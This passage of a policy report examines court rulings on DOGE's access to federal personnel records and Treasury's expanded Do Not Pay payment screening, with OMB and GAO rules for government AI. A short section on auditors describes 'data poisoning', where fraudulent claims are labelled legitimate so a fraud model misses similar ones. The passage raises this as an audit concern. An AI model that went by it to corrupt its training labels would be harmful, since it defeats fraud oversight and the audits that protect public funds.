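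King has the better argument on fairness. The plaintiffs had warned from the beginning that DOGE might misuse the data, and Hollander had rejected that theory of harm as too speculative. The government held the evidence they lacked. The practical harm was limited, though, because the stay had already suspended the injunction and the plaintiffs can now ask for a new one based on the corrected facts.

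The judges disagreed more bitterly about whether the stay decided the appeal. Richardson's group argued that it did, because the Supreme Court had considered the same injunction on the same evidence and must have concluded that the government would probably win. He relied on *Trump v. Boyle* (2025), in which the justices said that their interim orders should "inform" how lower courts handle similar cases. Judge James Wynn, writing for five judges, answered that an order without reasons binds the parties to its result and nothing more. He noted that the justices had stayed the injunction until the appeal was over, which would make little sense if the stay had already decided it. Only six of the 15 judges adopted Richardson's view, so it is not the court's holding.

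Vladeck, by contrast, thought the corrections should make the justices more cautious about accepting the administration's statements and about overriding trial judges on an incomplete record.

### Multiplying the odds

The full court also rejected an argument about probability from the August 2025 ruling. Richardson had pointed out that a plaintiff who must win on several independent issues is less likely to win overall than on any one of them. With a 75 percent chance on each of five issues, the chance of winning all five is 0.75⁵, or about 24 percent. By this reasoning, a plaintiff would need a very strong case on every issue to get an injunction.

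Nine judges dismissed this approach as a "mechanical algorithm". Heytens doubted that a judge could tell a 75 percent chance from an 80 percent one, and said Richardson had not explained what made two legal issues independent. Richardson replied that the rules of probability apply to judges too. Judge Marvin Quattlebaum added that lawyers put numbers on their chances every day when deciding whether to take or settle a case.

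The multiplication is sound, but each figure after the first has to be the chance of winning that issue assuming the plaintiff has won the earlier ones. Suppose the plaintiff has a 75 percent chance on the first issue, and a judge who agrees on it is 95 percent likely to agree on each of the other four. The overall chance is 0.75 × 0.95⁴, or about 61 percent. Richardson acknowledged that linked issues change the calculation, but nobody has a reliable way to measure the links, so the same case could look weak or strong depending on a judge's guess.

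### The ruling against the Office of Personnel Management

The OPM case went further than the others. In her June 2025 injunction, Cote described a "chaotic, irregular, and risky" process that began on the evening of the inauguration, when an official made an emergency request to give a six-person political team access to OPM's systems. She found that OPM then gave DOGE's staff far more access than they needed, while some of the career administrators who ran the databases lost their access until February 6. OPM produced training records for seven of the 17 DOGE staff, and four of those seven had received access before finishing the mandatory security course.

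She also distrusted part of the government's evidence. On February 19, 2025, Hogan told the court that none of five DOGE engineers "has" access to one of the personnel systems. This was literally true, but he left out something the judge needed to know, that OPM had granted access and revoked it less than two weeks earlier.

In December 2025 Cote refused to dismiss the case because OPM had not shown that its new policies would prevent further violations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Must Face Lawsuit Over DOGE Data Access* (2025). On October 20, 2026, she granted the plaintiffs summary judgment. She found that OPM had violated the Privacy Act in two ways, by disclosing records unlawfully and by failing to protect their security and confidentiality, according to *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* (Trujillo, 2026), a post by one of the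 plaintiffs' lawyers. These violations meant that the plaintiffs won under the Administrative Procedure Act.

The government had said that DOGE's staff needed the records to modernize OPM's technology. Cote found that earlier modernization projects had been done without personal information and that the government could not explain why this one was different. The evidence also did not show that modernization was the reason OPM had opened its systems so quickly and widely, according to FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* (2026). The government's lawyers argued mainly that the case was moot, meaning that a court had nothing left to fix, and Cote wrote that they "barely defend" the legality of the access.

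The mootness argument had some basis, since many DOGE staff had left the government, OPM had withdrawn their access and adopted new procedures, and DOGE's temporary organization had ended in July 2026. But a defendant that stops doing something during a lawsuit can start again once the case is over. Cote noted that OPM's reforms seemed to follow the court's deadlines, which suggested that the agency was responding to the lawsuit rather than changing its practices. The executive order that created DOGE was also still in force, and the permanent U.S. DOGE Service still existed. She concluded that the end of the temporary organization made a repeat less likely but did not rule it out.

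She has yet to decide on a remedy. The plaintiffs want her to order, among other things, the deletion of any data DOGE extracted. Trujillo argues that OPM should also repair its cybersecurity. Until she rules, the decision establishes that OPM broke the law but does not require it to do anything new.

The ruling does not bind judges in the other cases, and it rests partly on unusually candid emails in which OPM's leaders said they had no immediate use for the access. An agency that had documented a specific fraud search, the records it required and who would run it would be in a much stronger position. Cote held only that OPM had no good reason to show DOGE's staff so much personal data, not that they could never see any.

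### DOGE's own records

In October 2026 the Supreme Court also agreed to hear a case about whether DOGE can keep its own records from the public, FedScoop reported. The Freedom of Information Act gives anyone a right to request records from federal agencies, subject to exceptions. It covers some offices in the Executive Office of the President but not those that only advise and assist the president. To classify such an office, courts generally ask whether it has substantial authority of its own.

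The government has a stronger claim to secrecy if DOGE's central office looks like a group of advisers, but it then has more trouble explaining why agencies gave the office's staff administrator rights. It can answer that the central office advised while separate teams of agency employees did the work. That answer depends on who directed the teams, which Bates must also decide under the Privacy Act, and DOGE's emails could help settle the question. Records requests to the agencies themselves do not depend on the Supreme Court case. Social Security is plainly an agency, so the law already covers its emails about DOGE.

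## Current fraud-detection services and the rules that govern them

While judges were deciding whether DOGE's staff could see personal records, Treasury was turning Do Not Pay from a set of lists that agencies could consult into a check on most federal payments. Justin Marsico, who heads financial integrity at the Bureau of the Fiscal Service, said in GovCIO Media's *Treasury Expands Data Analytics to Combat Fraud, Improper Payments* that agencies had been "essentially on their own" in protecting their funds, and that Treasury was moving to a government-wide service. The new checks have stopped some payments to dead people, but there is much less evidence that they reduce other improper payments.

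### The payment order of March 2025

*Protecting America's Bank Account Against Fraud, Waste, and Abuse* (Federal Register, 2025), the executive order President Trump signed on March 25, 2025 (EO 14249), directs Treasury to set up checks on every payment it makes for other agencies. The suggested criteria are that the payee is alive and has a proper taxpayer number, that the bank account is open and belongs to the payee, and that a contract payment cites the contract's number.

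In fiscal 2024, federal offices outside Treasury with their own authority to pay made about 181 million payments worth over $1.5 trillion, or 22 percent of the money paid out. The order directs agencies to move most of this work to Treasury.

The order also changes how agencies apply the Privacy Act. It gave them 90 days to add a routine use that allows disclosure to Treasury to prevent fraud and improper payments, and it directed Treasury to waive matching agreements where the law allows. It is narrower than the silos order issued five days earlier because the data go to one department for a stated purpose. It cites health records as an example of data Treasury should not receive for this work.

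That August, OMB's director set out the detailed rules in *Preventing Improper Payments and Protecting Privacy Through Do Not Pay* (Vought, 2025), which gave agencies standard wording for the routine use and set conditions for the waivers. *Centralizing Access to Data to Prevent Improper Payments* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains these conditions. The match must use Do Not Pay data, and its only purpose must be to prevent or recover improper payments by checking eligibility, so a search for people to deport would not qualify. The match must also involve one paying agency's records or a state program that spends federal money, and the payment must fall into one of the listed categories, which exclude federal salaries.

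The waivers last until September 10, 2029. Agencies that use them must still sign a data-sharing agreement with Treasury, notify Congress and the public, train the officials involved, and give people notice of a match and a chance to contest it. A waiver removes the need for an agreement approved by the agency's data integrity board. This changes little if the boards are still as reluctant to refuse a match as GAO found them in 1993. Notice and the chance to contest a match matter more to someone whom the software has mistaken for a dead person.

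### One payment, from the agency to the bank

Suppose an agency owes a retired employee a monthly pension of $2,100, and the man died last week.

An agency can check a payment through Do Not Pay before asking Treasury to make it. Staff can look up one name and see the result immediately, or send a file of names and get the matches the next day. They can also have Do Not Pay monitor a list of regular payees, or connect their own payment software to it. Treasury recommends searching by first name, last name and an identifying number together, because a match on names alone is much weaker.

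A certifying officer at the agency then certifies the payment and is legally responsible for its correctness. These officers cannot review every payment because agencies make too many, so they rely on the software and procedures used to process them.

The agency sends the payment file to Treasury's Payment Automation Manager, where software compares the payees with Social Security's full death file. In the past, Treasury usually sent the money even when it found a match, and the agency reviewed the match afterward, unless the agency had arranged for an automatic stop, as the Office of Personnel Management had. Under the new process, Treasury returns matched payments to the agency before sending any money.

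Treasury added two more checks on September 30, 2026. One tests whether the bank account belongs to the payee. The other tests whether the file includes a taxpayer number in the right format, so it will catch a missing digit but not a stolen number.

Someone at the agency must then check whether the pensioner has died. The matching act's rules on verification and notice apply to this check, and some programs keep paying while the pensioner contests the match.

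The Defense Department reported for fiscal 2024 that most of its Do Not Pay matches were false positives, for instance because a vendor's taxpayer number was the same as a dead person's Social Security number. The department had historically judged every payment the service flagged to be proper. This could mean that the matches were poor or that the reviewers were too lenient, and an outside review of a sample of cases would help determine which.

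A correct match may also be irrelevant to the payment being checked. A contractor whom the government has barred from new contracts can still collect a Social Security pension and can often be paid under an existing contract. Agencies have to pay most contractors' invoices within 30 days or owe interest, which limits how long they can investigate.

### What the new checks have caught

Treasury has published two sets of results, in U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Successfully Implements New Safeguard to Stop Payments to Deceased Individuals*, from July 2026, and in an October announcement reported in *Treasury Expands Do Not Pay to 99% of Federal Programs* (2026):

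| | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments screened | 885 million | 1.1 billion |
| Value of payments screened | $2.77 trillion | $3.7 trillion |
| Payments returned to agencies | 4,900 | 13,500 |
| Value of payments returned | $99 million | $175 million |
| Payments returned per million screened | 5.5 | 12 |

The October figures amount to only about $47 per million dollars screened, but the check is automatic and the average returned payment was about $13,000. Recovering the money from an estate or a relative would have cost more than holding it back.

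The rate of returns also rose. If both counts began at the same time, Treasury returned about 8,600 of the last 215 million payments, or 40 per million, seven times the earlier rate. Treasury may have begun screening riskier programs, and Social Security was adding millions of missing deaths to its records, but more false matches would also raise the rate. According to the July release, agencies were to review the returned payments, but neither announcement gives the number of payees who turned out to be alive or how long they waited for their money.

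Treasury emphasizes access to Do Not Pay more than any other measure. It said that 99 percent of federal programs could use the service by October 2026, up from about 4 percent a year earlier. Use also grew, with Treasury screening 2.3 billion records in fiscal 2026, compared with 641 million the year before. Programs that sign up do not necessarily act on matches, however. For fiscal 2024, 48 of 62 reporting agencies said they used the service, and 15 of those 48 said it did not help them prevent improper payments.

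Older results are hard to compare with these. For fiscal 2020, Treasury reported that Do Not Pay had identified 22,800 improper payments worth $43.5 million, but it later replaced both measures.

Even a perfect check of death records would prevent only a small share of overpayments. The Congressional Research Service totaled the overpayments that agencies attributed to problems with particular kinds of data. Death data accounted for $1.5 billion of about $620 billion, or 0.2 percent. Data on the status of contractors and medical providers accounted for $232 billion, followed by medical, financial and employment data. The table is labeled fiscal 2024, but its total is nearly four times that year's $162 billion in improper payments, so it probably covers several years or counts some overpayments more than once. The ranking is still a useful guide to which kinds of data are linked to the most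 overpayments.

Treasury is adding data to cover more of these causes. In fiscal 2026 it added nine sources, including company registrations, audit findings on grant recipients and some verification against Social Security's Numident. However, some benefits depend on facts that no database records, such as how many months of the year a child lived with a parent.

One of the newer services copies very little data and does not merge files. When someone changes the bank account on a Social Security record, Social Security's software queries Treasury's system to check whether the new account looks legitimate. *Fighting fraud at financial agencies is ‘all about prevention’ and collaboration* (Bracken, 2026) quotes Marsico as saying that this query has stopped "tens of millions of dollars in fraud" and kept recipients from losing payments they live on. The figure is Treasury's own estimate.

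Treasury also analyzes the payment records it already holds. If a bank reports that a pensioner has died, Treasury can look for payments to the same person from other agencies. It can also find everyone paid by more than one program. Agencies do not have to send Treasury extra files for this, so limits on sharing data between agencies do little to restrict these analyses.

### Inspectors general and the 2026 task force

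The inspectors general run their own analytics through the pandemic committee's center. Congress extended the committee and widened its jurisdiction in 2025, but Thomas told Congress in January 2026 that the center was still neither permanent nor government-wide.

The administration also has a Task Force to Eliminate Fraud, under Vice President JD Vance. Treasury's July release mentions it alongside the new payment check but gives no separate results for it, so the task force's contribution cannot be measured from those figures.

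Nearly all the results so far come from matching records, which does not require AI. Some agencies also use machine learning. In November 2020, for example, the Small Business Administration and a contractor began using a model to rate loan-forgiveness applications by fraud risk and to clear batches of low-risk loans that an earlier screening had flagged. This saves reviewers' time, but a fraudulent loan that the model scores too low is cleared without anyone reviewing it.

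Criminals also use AI. Bracken reported that at an October 2026 conference, an official of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation described people trying to get into accounts with photographs taken from obituaries. Graham (2026), in *AI ‘is changing the game’ in fraud threats and prevention efforts*, reported a similar warning from the Social Security inspector general's office. Checking death records does not stop a thief who invents a living person, which is one reason to check bank accounts and identities as well.

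### Rules for the AI itself

GAO published an accountability framework for AI in 2021, with 31 practices grouped under governance, data, performance and monitoring. Each practice has questions for managers and procedures for auditors. To check privacy, for instance, an auditor reads the system's security and privacy assessments and finds out whether staff promptly fixed the problems identified. Agencies do not have to follow the framework, but it gives auditors a common standard.

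OMB's memoranda bind agencies. In April 2025 OMB replaced two Biden administration memoranda with M-25-21, on using AI, and M-25-22, on buying it. M-25-21 sets its strictest rules for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on people's rights or safety. A model used to decide whether a family keeps a benefit would ordinarily qualify.

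Before using such a system, an agency must test it under realistic conditions and write an impact assessment. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the assessment must cover data quality and possible effects on privacy and civil rights. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators and make sure a human can intervene. People harmed by a decision should be able to get a timely human review and appeal where appropriate. If a system cannot meet these requirements, the agency must stop using it.

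An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system, but only after finding in writing that meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably obstruct critical work. The agency must report the waiver to OMB and publish a summary. The officer works for the agency that wants the system, a weakness the data integrity boards share.

Under the memorandum, software does not count as AI if it only follows rules that people wrote. Michigan's MiDAS and Australia's Robodebt, which were among the worst past systems, worked that way, so a federal copy of either would need no AI impact assessment.

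It is harder to judge whether a risk score is a principal basis for a decision. An agency could say it is not, because examiners use the score only to choose which file to open first. That may be true if the examiners gather their own evidence, but not if they rely on the software's data and rules, as staff in Michigan did.

### Do agencies follow the rules?

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document that their high-impact systems met OMB's requirements. GAO examined OMB's guidance rather than the systems, so its study does not show how many did. A proper test would involve sampling fraud models and checking each one's test results, impact assessment and appeals.

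Agencies have a mixed record on older and simpler duties, such as the legal requirement to screen payments through Do Not Pay. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2023 that the department was not screening payments as required. The Small Business Administration's inspector general found that the agency had not checked some of the required databases and had paid more than $145 million in loans and grants to people or businesses listed in them.

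The Defense Department, which had rejected GAO's advice on fraud analytics, revised its fraud strategy in June 2025. The new version requires parts of the department to write plans for using analytics in certain areas. Thomas said the strategy still did not specify which analytics they should use or how to use them.

### GAO's study of AI and privacy

In its March 2026 study, GAO examined whether OMB's guidance covers the ways AI can harm privacy. GAO held a three-day online panel in January 2025 with 12 experts, three each from federal agencies, universities, nonprofits and private companies. They included the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and a lawyer from the privacy group EPIC. GAO asked the experts about conflicts of interest, recorded the discussions and used the transcripts to list risks and challenges.

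Several of the ten risks apply directly to fraud detection. AI can re-identify people by combining data sets that seem anonymous, which weakens the protection pseudonyms give. It can also infer sensitive information that none of the original records contained. Data can remain in a system after the original file is deleted, and it can be hard to remove.

The experts named 13 challenges in managing these risks. GAO set aside three that OMB could not reasonably be expected to solve: gaps in the law, the slowness of legislation, and a widespread belief that privacy is unattainable. It compared the other ten with five OMB documents:

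| Challenge | Does the guidance address it? | What GAO found missing |
|---|---|---|
| Workforce skills | Fully | – |
| Using privacy protections at scale | Fully | – |
| Auditing models that contain sensitive data | Partly | How to test them without exposing the data |
| Separating sensitive data from the rest | Partly | How to store the data so that staff can isolate them |
| Best practices for privacy | Partly | Clear rules for AI that agencies build themselves |
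| Performance measures and incentives | Partly | Measures of AI's effect on privacy |
| Public understanding of AI | Partly | How to make sure people know what they are consenting to |
| Privacy technology | Partly | Which tools can protect sensitive data |
| Openness about how AI uses data | Partly | How to cover AI in privacy impact assessments |
| Trade-offs between privacy and performance | Partly | What to consider when the two conflict |

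The lack of advice on auditing matters most for fraud models. To measure how often a model wrongly flags honest people, an agency needs real cases with known outcomes, and those files may contain tax, health or bank details. Made-up records would protect privacy but might lack the unusual combinations of details that cause false positives. An agency could let a few independent testers use the real files on a closed system, but OMB's guidance does not cover how to arrange this.

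A rating of "fully addressed" means only that the guidance covers the subject. GAO gave OMB this rating on workforce skills because the memoranda encourage agencies to recruit and train people, although Thomas had told Congress two months earlier that agencies still lacked people with AI skills, partly because of low pay and slow hiring. Nor does "partly addressed" mean that any agency has exposed data. The study provides good evidence of gaps in the guidance but little evidence of how many people those gaps have harmed.

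GAO recommended that OMB give examples of known privacy risks, and that it issue guidance or help agencies share information on the eight remaining challenges. OMB did not comment on the draft. GAO had also shared its preliminary ratings and asked why the guidance left these subjects out, but OMB did not explain.

### Who checks the systems?

On January 24, 2025, the White House dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, citing changing priorities. Since 2022 the law has required the president to give Congress 30 days' notice of such a removal, with detailed, case-specific reasons, but Trump provided neither. Eight of those dismissed sued in *Storch v. Hegseth*.

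In September 2025, federal district judge Ana Reyes in Washington ruled that the removals had broken the law but refused to reinstate the plaintiffs. She reasoned that missing 30 days in office was not irreparable harm, and that Trump could remove them again once he gave Congress the required notice and reasons. Without reinstatement, a president has little reason to obey the notice requirement, even though the ruling upheld it.

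The plaintiffs had led offices that produced some of the best evidence on fraud software and its limits, including the audits of Medicare's savings and the higher estimate of pandemic loan fraud.

The inspector general offices stayed open, and career auditors continued to publish. But future inspectors general know that a president can dismiss them without notice and that a court might not reinstate them. That could discourage criticism, and counting published audits would not reveal the effect. GAO does not answer to the president, but several agencies have refused to give it records.

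Privacy offices are supposed to find problems earlier. Each agency must have a senior privacy official with enough authority and access to its leaders to run a privacy program. In 2022, before the current expansion, officials at 20 of 24 major agencies told GAO that they had difficulty applying privacy rules to new technologies such as AI. Thirteen of them blamed a lack of guidance or expertise. GAO's 2025 panel recommended more money and staff, and privacy officers whose positions Congress protects by law.

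Auditors need technical staff as well. Thomas warned about "data poisoning", which means altering a model's training records to change its behavior. A criminal who got a set of fraudulent claims labeled as legitimate could cause the model to miss similar ones. To detect this, someone has to compare the labels with the original cases, which takes knowledge of both the software and the benefit program. Congress has considered a national academy to train digital staff for the government, much as the military academies train officers. Technology leaders convened by GAO in 2021 thought the academy might do best to focus on master's degrees, because agencies need advanced skills.

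### Would a stricter Privacy Act slow fraud prevention?

In March 2025 Senator Ron Wyden and three other Democrats introduced the Privacy Act Modernization Act. It would update the definitions in the Privacy Act of 1974, tighten the limits on sharing and matching data, and strengthen the penalties and people's right to sue. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. GAO's expert panel also wanted new legislation, and warned that agencies could interpret the 1974 law's "routine use" exception broadly to feed personal data into AI.

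Congress has been more willing to expand agencies' access to data. In February 2026 it passed the Ending Improper Payments to Deceased People Act, which made Treasury's access to Social Security's full death file permanent. A House bill would go much further by writing Trump's executive order on information silos into law.

Officials who fight fraud worry that stricter rules would add expense and delay. According to Bracken, Marsico said the Privacy Act almost seemed "optimized to make data-sharing in the fraud community difficult or burdensome". Each new data match can require a public notice, a legal review and a written agreement, and a fraud ring can move on before these are finished.

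Treasury's own results weaken the complaint about the Privacy Act. It extended access from 4 to 99 percent of programs in about a year without changing the Act, by relying on routine uses and waivers the law already allowed. The long delay over death records came from a restriction in the Social Security Act. Marsico also said that agencies needed to share more widely their expertise in complying with the Privacy Act, which suggests that some of the burden comes from inexperience.

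The effect of a stricter law would depend on which parts Congress changed. A narrow definition of routine use could block a useful match until Congress authorized it, as happened with tax data in the 1980s. Allowing people to collect damages when an agency willfully misuses their records would not delay a lawful match, nor would requiring agencies to log which of their employees open a file.
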